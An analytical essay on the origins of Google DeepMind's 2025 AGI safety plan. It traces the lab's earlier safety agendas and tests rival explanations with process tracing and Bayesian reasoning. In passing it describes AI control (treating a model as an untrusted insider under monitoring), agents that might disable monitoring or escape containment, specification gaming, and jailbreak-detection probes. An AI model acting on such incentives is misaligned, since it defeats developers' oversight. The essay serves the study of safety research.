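# Where the ideas in Google DeepMind's 2025 safety approach came from: hired critics or field-wide convergence

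## The document, the rival explanations and how to test them

On 2 April 2025 the AI lab Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a 145-page research plan (Fortune, 2025). It describes how the lab intends to keep artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks, from causing "severe harm". The paper uses that term for incidents bad enough to significantly harm humanity. Thirty people signed it. Before joining the lab, several of them had written on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers intend.

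That last fact suggests one explanation, that the lab hired its critics and they then shaped its plan. Another, just as easy to propose, is that most people in the field had come to similar views by 2025, so any competent team would have written roughly the same thing. Which explanation is closer to the truth matters to someone deciding whether to join a lab or argue with it from outside. The author list fits both, so choosing between them requires looking more closely at what the plan contains and thinking carefully about what would count as evidence.

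### What the plan contains

The 2025 approach sorts the dangers of AGI into four areas. Misuse is harm that a user intends and the developer does not, such as a hacker using a model to attack a power network. Misalignment is harm that the AI system knowingly causes against the developer's intent. Mistakes are harms that the system causes without knowing it. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, when changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm. Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse and misalignment. They leave out mistakes because they expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to deal with most of them. They also leave out structural risks because these often need new norms or institutions that no single developer can supply.

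The plan rests on five assumptions. AI will continue to develop much as it has, through learning on growing amounts of computation. Nothing in that process will stop AI from exceeding human ability. Powerful systems could plausibly arrive by 2030. AI that automates research could speed up further research. Finally, capability will grow fairly smoothly relative to inputs such as computing power and research effort, even if it grows very fast by the calendar. Because powerful systems could arrive soon, Shah and colleagues prefer "anytime" measures, which a developer could add at short notice to the way it already trains models. Because they expect smooth growth relative to inputs, they conclude that they can test and revise as they go, without planning now for arbitrarily capable systems. They consider slower research bets, such as applying formal mathematical methods to AI, worth investing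 in, but these are not the plan's main focus.

To prevent misuse, the lab first tests whether a model has dangerous capabilities. If it does, the lab trains the model to refuse harmful requests, monitors its use, restricts access and guards its weights (the learned numbers that make it work) against theft. Testers then try to break those protections. Google DeepMind already does this through its Frontier Safety Framework. A safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards.

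Shah and colleagues propose two lines of defence against misalignment. In the first, the lab tries to train an aligned model, using three kinds of work. Amplified oversight uses AI systems to help people judge outputs that they could not judge alone; in one version, two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge. "Guiding model behavior" covers ways of using those judgements to train the model. Robust training widens the range of training cases so that the model also behaves well in unfamiliar ones. The second line limits the harm if the first fails. Shah and colleagues treat the model as an untrusted insider, like an employee who could be working against the company, and borrow access control, logging and monitoring from computer security. Monitors pass suspicious behaviour up to more capable and more expensive monitors. Many researchers call this "AI control".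 Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, is one of several research areas meant to strengthen both lines.

Shah and colleagues claim little novelty for the plan. They offer it as a roadmap of the research areas they think a frontier AI company should invest in most. They describe their discussion as "most similar" to an earlier one by Anthropic, a rival lab, but with more weight on robust training, monitoring and security. In the lab's announcement, *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) present the paper as a starting point for conversations with the wider industry. Google (2025) used the same phrase in a notice the next day, and Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025) described the paper similarly.

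Filan (2025), an interviewer who knew the field, made the point more bluntly in *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*. He told Albanie, a co-author, that the paper seemed "mostly pretty normal stuff" and asked whether people in AI safety already knew all of it. Albanie answered that a lack of novelty might be a sign of a mature field. He added that the aim was to lay out the approach, justify its choices and expose it to criticism both inside and outside the company. If that is right, it is more interesting to ask who chose these ideas over others, and why, than who thought of them.

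### Who counts as a hired critic

A hired critic is a researcher who had publicly criticised mainstream alignment methods or lab plans, or proposed alternatives, before the lab employed them. The label fits some of the thirty authors much better than others. Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind, so he does not count as a hire. Albanie was hired from an assistant professorship in computer vision, a background that gives little reason to call him a critic. He told Filan that he contributed mostly to the section on assumptions.

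The word "critic" is also ambiguous because mainstream views change. A proposal that was an alternative when its author first wrote it may be standard by the time a lab publishes it, and Filan's reaction suggests that this had already happened to much of the plan. So someone could have been a real critic when hired and still have contributed only ideas that the lab would have had without them a year or two later.

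"Hired" is imprecise as well, since outsiders can shape a plan without being employed. Dragan and colleagues name two nonprofit safety organisations, Apollo Research and Redwood Research, as advisers on the misalignment section of the latest Frontier Safety Framework. So it makes little sense to ask whether "the critics" influenced "the plan". A testable claim has to specify a person, an idea and what the person did with that idea.

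### Four meanings of "the idea came from X"

People say that an idea in a plan came from somebody when they mean at least four different things:

1. X invented it.
2. X brought it into the lab, where nobody had been working with it.
3. X got it adopted, by persuading whoever decided what went into the plan.
4. X raised its priority, so that something already in the plan got more staff, more pages or an earlier place.

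The second line of defence uses access control and audit logs, which computer security had long before anyone worried about misaligned models, and Shah and colleagues credit that field with "significant inspiration". Treating an AI model as the suspected insider was a further step, which someone inside or outside the lab took first. Someone then introduced the idea to the lab's safety team, someone agreed to make it half of the misalignment strategy, and someone decided to give security and monitoring more emphasis than Anthropic had. A different person or committee could have been responsible for each of these four steps.

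Each meaning requires different evidence. Dated publications can settle most questions about who invented an idea. Showing that X brought an idea into the lab requires the lab's own documents from before X arrived. The best evidence of adoption is in drafts, comments and records of meetings, which companies rarely publish. The amount of space an idea gets from one plan to the next indicates its priority, though it is only a rough guide to staff and money.

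Each meaning also has its own counterfactual about what the document would have said had the lab not hired X. If X raised the priority of an idea, the document would still have included it without X, but with lower priority. Checking only whether the idea would have appeared misses that influence. Conversely, a hire may have invented an idea years earlier that had since spread so widely that the lab would have used it anyway. The hire then deserves credit for the idea, but hiring them did not affect whether it appeared in the document.

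### Five explanations

One explanation is that somebody joined the lab, argued for an idea, and changed the plan. This requires individual researchers to have some say in the lab's direction, and Albanie describes a team where they do. Filan asked him why the lab should keep funding interpretability, which according to the plan had not yet enabled safety-critical applications. Albanie answered in part that team members differ in research taste and that the team lets their views inform its overall direction, which he called a combination of bottom-up and top-down. This shows how a hire could raise an idea's priority, but not that any particular hire did.

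*Field-wide convergence* means that several groups reach similar ideas because they share sources, evidence or problems, without needing any one person to carry the ideas between them. The plan assumes that powerful AI could arrive by 2030, be built with roughly today's methods and become more capable than its overseers. Anyone who believes this already has strong reasons to want AI help with oversight and to favour measures that fit the current training process. Two teams could therefore reach these conclusions independently, which makes convergence more plausible.

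One possible explanation is that the lab imitated a rival, adopting ideas because a competitor had adopted them. The stated similarity to Anthropic's earlier discussion is a reason to take this seriously. Any copying was selective, though, because the same passage departs from OpenAI's approach. OpenAI had focused on automating alignment research, whereas Shah and colleagues treat automation as a way to speed up the work and decline to make it the primary aim.

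The lab may also have adopted ideas because they worked in its own experiments, or because an experiment exposed the problem they address. Dragan and colleagues point to the lab's examples of specification gaming, where an AI system achieves its goal in a way that its instructor did not intend. They also cite its work on MONA, a training method meant to keep any long-term planning by an AI system understandable to people. This explanation overlaps with the first because some of the people who ran the experiments may be hires. If a newcomer proposes a project and it succeeds, both the hiring and the result help explain why the lab adopted the idea.

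Google's corporate priorities could also explain the plan. The company sells AI products, deals with regulators and reviews its research against its own published principles. Dragan and colleagues describe two internal bodies involved in this: an AGI Safety Council that Legg leads, and a Responsibility and Safety Council that the lab's chief operating officer co-chairs. A business with products to ship has reason to prefer safety measures that leave its existing methods in place. Shah and colleagues derive the same preference from short timelines, so an outsider cannot tell from their stated reason alone which explanation is right.

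The list has gaps. Advice from Redwood or Apollo, for example, is neither a hire nor strictly convergence, since identifiable people brought the ideas to DeepMind. More importantly, the five explanations can act together. A hire may push for an idea that a rival has just made respectable, and an experiment may then convince managers who were already looking for something that fitted the product schedule. Such mixtures are normal in social research. Zaks (2017), in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)*, a paper on how political scientists weigh competing explanations, calls mutually exclusive explanations "exceedingly rare". When she reanalysed a well-known study of the Fashoda crisis and allowed the explanations to be related in other ways, the same evidence supported new and sometimes contradictory conclusions.

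### Process tracing and its four tests

A statistical comparison is impossible here because there is only one document to explain and no second Google DeepMind that hired differently. Political scientists often face this problem when they study a single war or reform. One method they use is process tracing, which tests explanations of a single case by looking for the traces each would leave. Collier (2011) stresses in *Understanding Process Tracing* that the method begins with good descriptions of the situation at a series of moments, because without them nobody can say what changed, let alone why.

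The political scientist Stephen Van Evera formulated the method's four standard tests in 1997. Collier classifies them by whether failing the test rules out an explanation and whether passing is enough to establish it.

| Test | If the explanation passes | If it fails | What a pass does to its rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | More plausible, unconfirmed | Slightly weaker | Weakens them slightly |
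| Hoop | Still in the running, unconfirmed | Eliminated | Weakens them somewhat |
| Smoking gun | Confirmed | Somewhat weaker, still alive | Weakens them substantially |
| Doubly decisive | Confirmed | Eliminated | Eliminates them |

A blog post in which a hire argued for robust training before joining would be "straw in the wind" evidence, making the hire's influence a little more likely. But if dozens of people were writing similar posts, we would expect to find one by a hire anyway, so it would add very little. The plan's remark about its similarity to Anthropic's discussion is the same kind of weak evidence for imitation.

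Hoop tests mostly concern dates. If a hire brought an idea into the lab, then the idea must be missing from the lab's work before the hire arrived; an earlier internal project on the same idea eliminates the claim. It eliminates that claim only, since the hire may still have raised the idea's priority. The hire must also have arrived before the text was settled. Albanie told Filan that the authors were writing part of the assumptions section in late 2024, so somebody who joined in the spring of 2025 could not have shaped that draft from inside. (Asked when work on the document as a whole had begun, he had no good answer, which leaves the hoop rather wide for everything else.)

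Decisive evidence for the hired-critics explanation might be a dated memo in which a hire proposes treating the model as an untrusted insider, with a reply from the plan's lead author accepting the proposal for the reasons in the memo. Not finding one would prove very little, because companies do not usually publish their memos.

A doubly decisive test would require something like the complete drafts, comments and minutes, showing that the idea was absent until one person proposed it, that nobody else was working towards it, and that the decision depended on that person's argument. Collier, following the political scientist Andrew Bennett, notes that single tests this strong are rare in social science and that researchers more often reach that standard by combining weaker ones.

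Collier also warns against treating the four boxes as rigid, using a Sherlock Holmes story in which a racehorse trainer dies with an unusual surgical knife on him. If such knives are extraordinarily odd things to carry, the knife is a smoking gun for the theory that he meant to injure the horse, but if they are merely uncommon, it is only a straw in the wind. Similarly, the strength of a match between a hire's old essays and the 2025 approach as evidence depends on how many other people had written the same thing, which can't be learned from the essays and the plan alone.

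Holmes can clear the human suspects one at a time until only the horse is left because a single blow killed the trainer. But ideas in a thirty-author plan can have several causes at once, so showing that imitation played a part does not, on its own, rule out hiring as a cause.

### Putting numbers on the evidence

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, regard the four named tests as unnecessary, on the ground that evidence always supports an explanation to some degree and never simply passes or fails it. They work directly with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. For two competing explanations it takes a simple form:

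posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how plausible the first explanation was, relative to the second, before the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under the other. One estimates it by asking how surprising the evidence would be if the first explanation were true, and then if the second were.

The numbers in this example are all invented. The first explanation is that an idea's presence in the 2025 approach depended on a particular hire, and the second is that it did not. Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 3, which gives the first explanation a probability of 25%. Someone then finds that the hire had written about the idea before joining.

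If the idea was common, a match is likely whether or not the plan depended on the hire. Suppose the probability of a match is 0.9 if the plan depended on the hire and 0.6 if it did not. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, which moves the odds of dependence from 1:3 to 1:2. The probability of dependence rises from 25% to about 33%, so it is still the less likely explanation.

If the idea was rare, the match is much less likely without the hire. If its probability is 0.9 with the hire and 0.1 without, the ratio is now 9 and the odds become 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. In both cases the hire wrote the same sort of essay and the plan contained the same sort of passage, but fewer other people could have been the source if the idea was rare.

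This is a reason to look for features peculiar to the 2025 approach. Filan remarked that the field usually divides alignment into two problems, getting good oversight and preventing the model from going wrong despite it. The 2025 approach has three parts because it treats "guiding model behavior" separately. It also uses the term "amplified oversight" where most people say "scalable oversight". Albanie explained that one reason was that people had used the older term for too many things. Finding the three-way division in someone's earlier writing would be stronger evidence of a source than finding another endorsement of good oversight.

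Even the rare match is not proof. Fairfield and Charman measure the weight of evidence in decibels, defined as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. They suggest that evidence needs around 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000 to 1, to decide strongly between two explanations. The common match comes to about 1.8 decibels and the rare one to about 9.5.

The starting odds matter too. A sceptic who began at 1 to 9 would reach only even odds after the rare match, and 1 to 6 after the common one. Fairfield and Charman suggest that authors may report only likelihood ratios and let readers apply their own priors, which seems sensible here because readers are likely to disagree so much.

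The figure of 0.6 in the example is for "It did not depend on the hire", which covers several different explanations, and Fairfield and Charman insist on naming concrete rivals. A suspect's glove at a murder scene is weaker evidence against the suspect if the alternative culprit is a vengeful former spouse with access to the suspect's belongings than if it is a stranger. Suppose, still with invented numbers, that the common match has a probability of 0.8 under convergence, 0.7 under imitation, 0.6 under the lab's own results and 0.3 under corporate priorities. With equal weights these average 0.6. But the match favours the hire over corporate priorities by 3 to 1 and over convergence by only 1.125 to 1, which is very weak evidence. Old essays by hires therefore do little to distinguish hiring from convergence, the two explanations that people most want to tell apart.

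Mixed causes need similar handling. Fairfield and Charman turn them into mutually exclusive hypotheses by grading how much each cause contributed. Here the grades could include mostly the hire, mostly convergence, and both in roughly equal measure. The boundaries between grades are fuzzy and the grading lengthens the calculations, but it stops an analyst from counting evidence for one cause as evidence against another when both were at work.

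An insider's statement is weak evidence for an explanation when the insider would probably have said the same thing even if the explanation were false. In an example from Fairfield and Charman, a president's adviser credits a pension reform to the president's appeals to the public. If the true cause was bribery, the adviser might well tell the same story. Albanie's comment about a mature field raises the odds of convergence only slightly, because a co-author presenting a company's plan has some reason to describe it as common sense even if one colleague had fought for half of it.

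### Evidence that repeats itself

The formula can be applied repeatedly, with the odds after one piece of evidence serving as the starting odds for the next. This makes it easy to go badly wrong. Suppose the hire with the rare idea wrote an essay about it, gave a talk and discussed it on a podcast, all before joining the lab. Counting these as three separate matches, each with a ratio of 9, multiplies the odds by 729 and raises them from 1:3 to 243:1.

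That is far too much. Once the essay is known, the talk and the podcast are hardly surprising, because this hire would have repeated the same ideas whether or not the plan later depended on them. If the talk has a probability of 0.95 under both explanations, given the essay, its likelihood ratio is 1. The same goes for the podcast, so the odds stay at 3 to 1. The rule is to ask how probable each new item is given the explanation *and* everything already counted.

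Evidence from different sources may still not be independent. Fairfield and Charman imagine an informant who tells a researcher a story in December that a newspaper had published the previous May. The interview cannot have influenced the article, but the informant may have read it, so the two together are weaker evidence than two independent accounts. Similarly, two co-authors who remember a decision the same way may have discussed it since. If a hire helped write the plan, a citation in it to their earlier paper adds little to the fact that they were on the team and cared about the subject.

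Fairfield and Charman concede that assigning probabilities to qualitative evidence involves a good deal of arbitrariness, but they value the exercise partly because it shows where people disagree. Two readers who draw opposite conclusions from the same old essay may find that they differ only on how common the idea was at the time, which they can check.

### When more than one cause was enough

The most natural test of a hire's influence is to ask whether the idea would still be in the plan if that person had not been hired. The test fails in cases of overdetermination, where two or more causes were each enough to produce the result.

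Suppose that a newly hired researcher and the lab's security engineers both pressed for treating the model as an untrusted insider, and that either would have succeeded alone. The idea would have survived the removal of either one, so by the simple test neither caused it. That is absurd, since they were the only people arguing for it. A related case is probably more common in organisations. The researcher proposes the idea first and wins, so the engineers, who would have proposed it six months later, never need to. The researcher did bring the idea in and get it adopted, but the finished plan would have contained it anyway, provided that the deadline left the engineers enough time to get it adopted themselves.

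This possibility weakens the result from the rare match. The probability of 0.1 assumed that if the plan did not depend on the hire, the hire had no part in it. Suppose instead that there are three possibilities, again with invented numbers: the plan depended on the hire (25%), the hire brought the idea but it would have arrived anyway (25%), or the hire had no part (50%). A rare match has a probability of 0.9 in each of the first two cases and 0.1 in the third. After the match, the probabilities are 45%, 45% and 10%. It is now 90% likely that the hire brought the idea into the lab, but the odds that the plan *depended* on the hire are only 9 to 11, slightly worse than even, compared with 3 to 1 in the simpler calculation. Better evidence of the same type would not help separate the first two cases, because an old essay is equally probable whether or not someone else was about to propose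 the same thing.

It can help to ask why an idea has the form, wording and prominence it has in the plan, as well as why it is there. Two causes that would each have put an idea into a plan would seldom have given it the same form, timing and prominence. Security engineers, for example, might have written about the insider threat in the vocabulary of their trade and given it a subsection, whereas an alignment researcher might have made it one of two lines of defence. If another lab that never employed the person published the same idea at about the same date, the idea did not need that person to reach a lab's plan, although this leaves open who brought it into Google DeepMind's.

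## What changed between the lab's earlier plans and the 2025 approach

DeepMind, which became Google DeepMind in 2023, has published outlines of its safety research since at least 2017. Reading them in order shows which parts of the 2025 approach the lab already had and which it added late. A claim that a hire brought an idea into the lab fails if an outline published before the hire joined already contains that idea. An idea's absence from the early outlines is weaker evidence, because the lab may have used it internally for years before anyone published it.

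### Teaching an agent what people want, 2017–2018

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a suite of small simulated environments, built at DeepMind, to test whether learning agents behave safely. In each one, the agent sees a reward, while the researchers keep a hidden measure of what they actually want. If the two differ, an agent can earn a high reward while doing badly by the hidden measure, which is a specification problem. If they agree and the agent still misbehaves, for example because conditions have changed since training or an adversary has interfered, it is a robustness problem. This distinction is close to the split between oversight and robustness that Filan called usual for the field in 2025.

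In September 2018 the lab's safety researchers started a blog. Its first post, by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini, added a third heading, assurance, which covers monitoring and controlling a system once it is running. Victoria Krakovna, later a co-author of the 2025 approach, announced the blog under the username Vika. *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (Vika, 2018) quotes the post's warning that the lab's views would "inevitably evolve".

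Two months later Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed a way to solve the specification half of the problem. A user gives feedback on what an agent does, a second model learns to predict that feedback, and the agent trains on the second model's ratings. This works only if judging an outcome is easier than producing it. For tasks too complex for a person to judge, agents trained this way would help the user evaluate the next agent, which would then help evaluate the one after that. They called this recursive reward modelling. It is essentially the same idea as amplified oversight in the 2025 approach, which came more than six years later. They also listed five ways to establish that an agent deserves trust, including design choices, testing and interpretability.

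The clearest difference is that their agenda relied more on training than the 2025 approach does. Leike and colleagues listed disabling monitoring systems and evading containment among the bad incentives an agent might have. They hoped to remove all such incentives by teaching the agent the correct reward, and described reward modelling as "a one-stop solution for this entire class of safety problems". Shah and colleagues expect that in practice "there will remain some holes" in training, so they also plan for a model that is already misaligned. The 2025 approach also adds misuse to the problems it covers. The 2018 agenda concerned a single agent and a single user, and left aside whose preferences the agent should follow.

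The lab preferred practical measures from the start, however. In 2018, Leike and colleagues wanted a "minimal viable product" for alignment that would cost no more and perform no worse than the alternatives, so that nobody would have a reason to build unaligned agents instead. The lab was therefore looking for methods that developers could adopt cheaply, long before it had Gemini models to ship. Google already owned the lab by then, so the preference may have had a commercial motive, but it cannot have begun with pressure from the current product line.

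### Preparing for training to fail, 2022–2024

By May 2022 DeepMind had two teams working on alignment. The Scalable Alignment Team wanted AI systems to criticise their own answers, so that human judges would miss less. It also wanted to check that a system's explanations matched its real reasoning, and to search deliberately for failures that do not occur in normal use. These plans cover much of what the 2025 approach calls amplified oversight and robust training. The Alignment Team ran a larger number of small projects. It defined its problem as an AI system knowingly acting against its designers' wishes, and the 2025 approach defines misalignment in almost the same way, including the condition that the system acts knowingly. Many people at the time endorsed better oversight, but fewer defined misalignment by what the system knows, so the shared definition is better evidence of where the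 wording came from.

That summer the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky published 43 arguments for expecting AGI to end in catastrophe. Eight members of the Alignment Team gave their verdicts anonymously in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. They broadly agreed that human-level ability is not a natural stopping point, which became one of the five assumptions in 2025. They disagreed about whether capabilities would increase smoothly, and listed this among the causes of their other disagreements. One respondent remarked that fast gains need not be discontinuous, a distinction that became part of the 2025 assumption about smooth growth. Either the team had come to agree by then, or the 2025 paper needed a single view to plan around and its authors chose one. The paper argues for the assumption over several pages, but this does not establish which explanation is correct.

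The eight also concluded that they should improve "capability monitoring and control" and continue research on interpretability. To make systems less likely to pursue goals ruthlessly, they suggested judging how a system reaches an answer as well as the answer itself, limiting what it knows about its own situation, and confining it to narrow domains. In 2025 the lab grouped measures of this type under the heading "safer design patterns".

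Even the structure of the 2025 approach has a precedent in the team's own work. Shah and colleagues use the word "enablers" for interpretability and the other research areas that support both lines of defence. *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (Vika, 2022) collects twelve of the team's posts. One by Vika, from June 2022, divides alignment research into "components and enablers". The team used the same division in strategy slides it shared in March 2023. The components were better oversight and ways to stop a model from pursuing the wrong goal in unfamiliar situations. The enablers were mostly ways of detecting a dangerous model, such as interpretability and tests of its capabilities. The team also hoped that these techniques would not have to withstand a misaligned superintelligence, which resembles the later decision not to plan for arbitrarily capable systems. But the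 slides had no separate category for security measures for a misaligned model already in use.

*AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, August 2024) listed three "big bets" from the previous eighteen months: amplified oversight, frontier safety (mainly testing for dangerous capabilities) and interpretability. These did not "necessarily add up to a systematic way of addressing risk", so the team was mapping out how misalignment could arise and using the map to set priorities. The team thought even perfect amplified oversight might fail, because a model can behave well wherever people supervise it and badly in situations unlike its training. They had already researched this failure, which they called goal misgeneralisation, and said that dealing with it would require adversarial training, uncertainty estimation, monitoring and more.

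Almost the whole argument for giving robust training and monitoring a larger role was therefore public more than seven months before the 2025 approach. The team's stated reason was a gap in its existing plan, which its own work had helped to expose. New staff may also have contributed to the change. The team grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024, so it had nearly doubled by the time it was rethinking its plan. The dates alone are not enough to tell whether this hiring influenced the new priorities.

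### What was new in 2025

Each date in this table is the latest that the idea could have reached the lab, since finding an older document could only make the date earlier.

| Element | First appearance in the series | What the 2025 approach brought |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified oversight | 2018, as recursive reward modelling | A fuller statement |
| Robust training | 2017, as the problem of robustness; searches for hidden failures by 2022 | New emphasis |
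| Monitoring | 2018, under "assurance"; by name in 2022 | New emphasis |
| Treating the model as an untrusted insider | 2025, after a mention of the "control framework" in 2024 | A new idea for the series |
| Interpretability | 2018, as a way to establish trust | A fuller statement, with less prominence than in 2024 |
| Safer design choices | 2018, with specific proposals in 2022 | A fuller statement, under one heading |
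| Safety cases | 2025 | A new form for an old question |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. For current models, the argument can simply be that they are unable to cause severe harm, though Shah and colleagues warn that this may soon stop working. Later arguments might show that monitoring would catch a harmful action in time, that training gave the model the intended goal, or that researchers understand the finished model well enough to certify it. Shah and colleagues consider the last a long way off. Leike and colleagues had already written in 2018 that developers would need to supply evidence that their agents were aligned enough to trust. The 2025 approach adds a useful format for presenting that evidence but hardly changes the lab's direction.

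Treating the model as an untrusted insider is the best remaining candidate for an idea that somebody brought in late. It too has a partial predecessor, because the 2018 agenda included the possibility that an agent might try to escape containment. The 2025 approach seems to be new in organising half of its misalignment strategy around the possibility that training has failed.

A later hire could at most have raised the priority of robust training and monitoring. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) give a different reason for the rise of monitoring. They write that it had long been part of the team's thinking and became a priority for experiments "a couple of years ago" because the lab seemed likely to need it soon in practice. That places the change around the time of the 2024 summary. However, this is a recollection by two of the team's leaders, and if a colleague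 had persuaded them to prioritize monitoring, they would have had little reason to say so in a progress report.

This July 2026 summary is the latest plan in the series. Shah and Farquhar still recommend the 2025 approach as the best account of the team's overall vision, but the team's priorities within it have changed. In 2025, getting a model to reason in a form that people can read was one of several examples of a safer design pattern. In the 2026 summary, keeping that written reasoning (the "chain of thought") readable was the first highlight. By then the team had also published a separate roadmap for AI control and moved much of its effort towards getting safety work into Gemini.

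### Why the interpretability team turned away from sparse autoencoders

The best-documented change of this period was in interpretability, one of the plan's categories. In August 2024 Shah, Farquhar and Dragan reported that their interpretability researchers had lately concentrated on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, as a combination of "latents", only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hoped that each latent would correspond to one concept a person could recognise, which would show them what the model was representing. The team had published two improved designs and released Gemma Scope, a set of autoencoders covering every layer of two of Google's openly available models.

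In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced that the team was giving lower priority to fundamental research on sparse autoencoders. Nobody has a list of the concepts that a language model "really" uses, so nobody could check directly whether the autoencoders' latents were correct. The team instead tested whether autoencoders helped with a practical task that they could describe and score without mentioning interpretability.

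The task was to detect harmful intent in a user's prompt, even when the user had added a jailbreak, text that tricks a model into complying. Smith and colleagues used 4,046 examples to train classifiers on the internal activity of Gemma 2 9B, one of the two models. They tested the classifiers on 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. Some test prompts looked harmful but weren't, such as those that only asked the model to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters.

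They expected autoencoders to do better on these unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier that can use only a handful of meaningful latents should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data. They compared the autoencoders with a linear probe, one of the simplest kinds of classifier, which takes a weighted sum of the model's raw internal activity. They scored the probe by the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

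The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Classifiers that used a single latent could not fit the training data. Classifiers that used about twenty latents could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts, which was the reverse of the prediction. Adapting the autoencoders to chat data closed only about half of the gap.

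A further test suggested that the autoencoders were losing relevant information. If nothing were missing, a linear probe trained on activity rebuilt from the latents should do as well as one trained on the model's original activity. On familiar test data, the probe on rebuilt activity scored only 0.0018 lower. On the unfamiliar prompts, where a safety monitor would most need the missing information, it scored 0.048 lower with the Gemma Scope autoencoders and 0.039 lower with the adapted ones.

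The autoencoders did help clean the data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and the researchers realised that only their harmless examples contained questions. They removed this and similar accidental formatting differences before the main comparison. That probably helped the linear probe as well, so the comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders.

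Smith and colleagues write that these results alone would not have made them change course. They also cite failures by other groups on related tasks. For example, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match autoencoders on several tasks where autoencoders had at first looked promising. Two of its five authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also worked on the DeepMind project, so this finding is not fully independent. But other groups had found similar problems when they used autoencoders to remove knowledge from models or to steer their behaviour.

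Sam Marks, who also works on interpretability, argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not beat a linear probe at this task, so the result was evidence about the usefulness of interpretability in general more than about this method. Smith and colleagues had conceded that, in hindsight, they were unsure whether an ideal autoencoder should win. A member of the team replied to Marks that their change of view rested on several failed applications, on known defects such as missing concepts, and on how contrived the few successes seemed. He said the team disagreed about how much weight the experiment deserved, and called it the more "emotionally salient" factor. That is a good reason to be careful with insiders' explanations of why they changed their minds, since they may emphasize a vivid experiment over a gradual loss of confidence that mattered more.

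Later evidence has mostly supported the decision. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. That result cannot have influenced a choice made a year earlier, but it makes it more likely that DeepMind's researchers were responding to a real weakness than following a fashion. The lab has since released a second set of autoencoders for outside researchers, so it did not abandon the method entirely. The team has also worked on probes and published some of what it learned about making them ready for use in Gemini.

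This episode is strong evidence that the lab's own results can change its priorities. The researchers who turned away from sparse autoencoders had invested heavily in them and made a prediction that failed, and they published the numbers. Four of the eight also co-wrote the 2025 approach. There is no sign that a newly hired critic persuaded reluctant colleagues. Convergence may also have played a part, since other groups were reaching similar conclusions from similar failed experiments.

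Poor results do not always have this effect. By August 2024 the team's experiments on debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a judge, had also gone badly. Theory suggested that when only the debaters had all the relevant information, debate should work about as well as showing everything to the judge, but it did much worse. When the judge already had the information, weak AI judges did no better with a debate than without one. Yet amplified oversight remained a leading part of the 2025 approach, and Shah and Farquhar write that by 2026 most of the work in that area was debate experiments. The researchers had blamed the judges, which they thought they could improve by training. They had no comparable remedy for autoencoders. Someone had to judge which failures were fixable, and a persuasive colleague could have influenced that judgment without the experimental results showing it.

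### What a published plan hides

The 2025 approach appeared within weeks of the interpretability team's turn away from sparse autoencoders, but barely reflects it. It still treats interpretability as an enabler, as in 2023. Shah and colleagues do call the field "quite nascent", but someone who had read only the successive plans would not guess that the team had just dropped its main line of research. A plan can describe the work too generally to show even a large, well-documented change of method.

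Publication dates also lag behind decisions. The team was already revising its approach in August 2024, so the document spent at least seven months in preparation. This narrows the period left open by Albanie's uncertain answer about the document's origins. A researcher who joined in early 2025 arrived after the team had publicly explained why oversight alone was not enough, and could at most have affected how it developed that point. But nobody outside the lab knows how many drafts there were, or whether the treatment of security changed between the first and the last.

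Earlier outlines were incomplete as well. The team described its March 2023 slides as a work in progress that DeepMind had not officially endorsed, and gave them a more modest title after some readers took them for everything the team had thought about alignment. An idea missing from those slides is only weak evidence that nobody at the lab was working on it. In 2022, researchers on the Alignment Team could start a project once they had convinced their manager and found enough collaborators, so work could begin well before it appeared in any plan.

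In July 2026 Shah and Farquhar wrote that the team's experiments on debate were still unpublished, along with most of its contributions to developing safeguards against severe risks. Early work on the untrusted insider may also be unpublished. The first public plan to feature the idea dates from 2025, but the published plans don't show whether, for example, the lab's security engineers proposed it in 2023 or a new researcher did in 2024.

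## Authorship, careers and insiders' accounts

The lab's published plans do not show who proposed treating the model as an untrusted insider, or when. Learning more requires looking at who is named on the 2025 approach, what they did before it, and what two of them have since said about it in long interviews.

### Reading the byline

Rohin Shah is listed first on the paper. The next 23 names carry an asterisk, which Shah and colleagues explain as "core contributor, alphabetical order". They are sorted by first name, from Alex Irpan to Zachary Kenton. Six names without an asterisk follow: Dave Orr, Shane Legg, Noah Goodman, Allan Dafoe, Four Flynn and Anca Dragan. These six are not in alphabetical order, and the paper does not explain their order.

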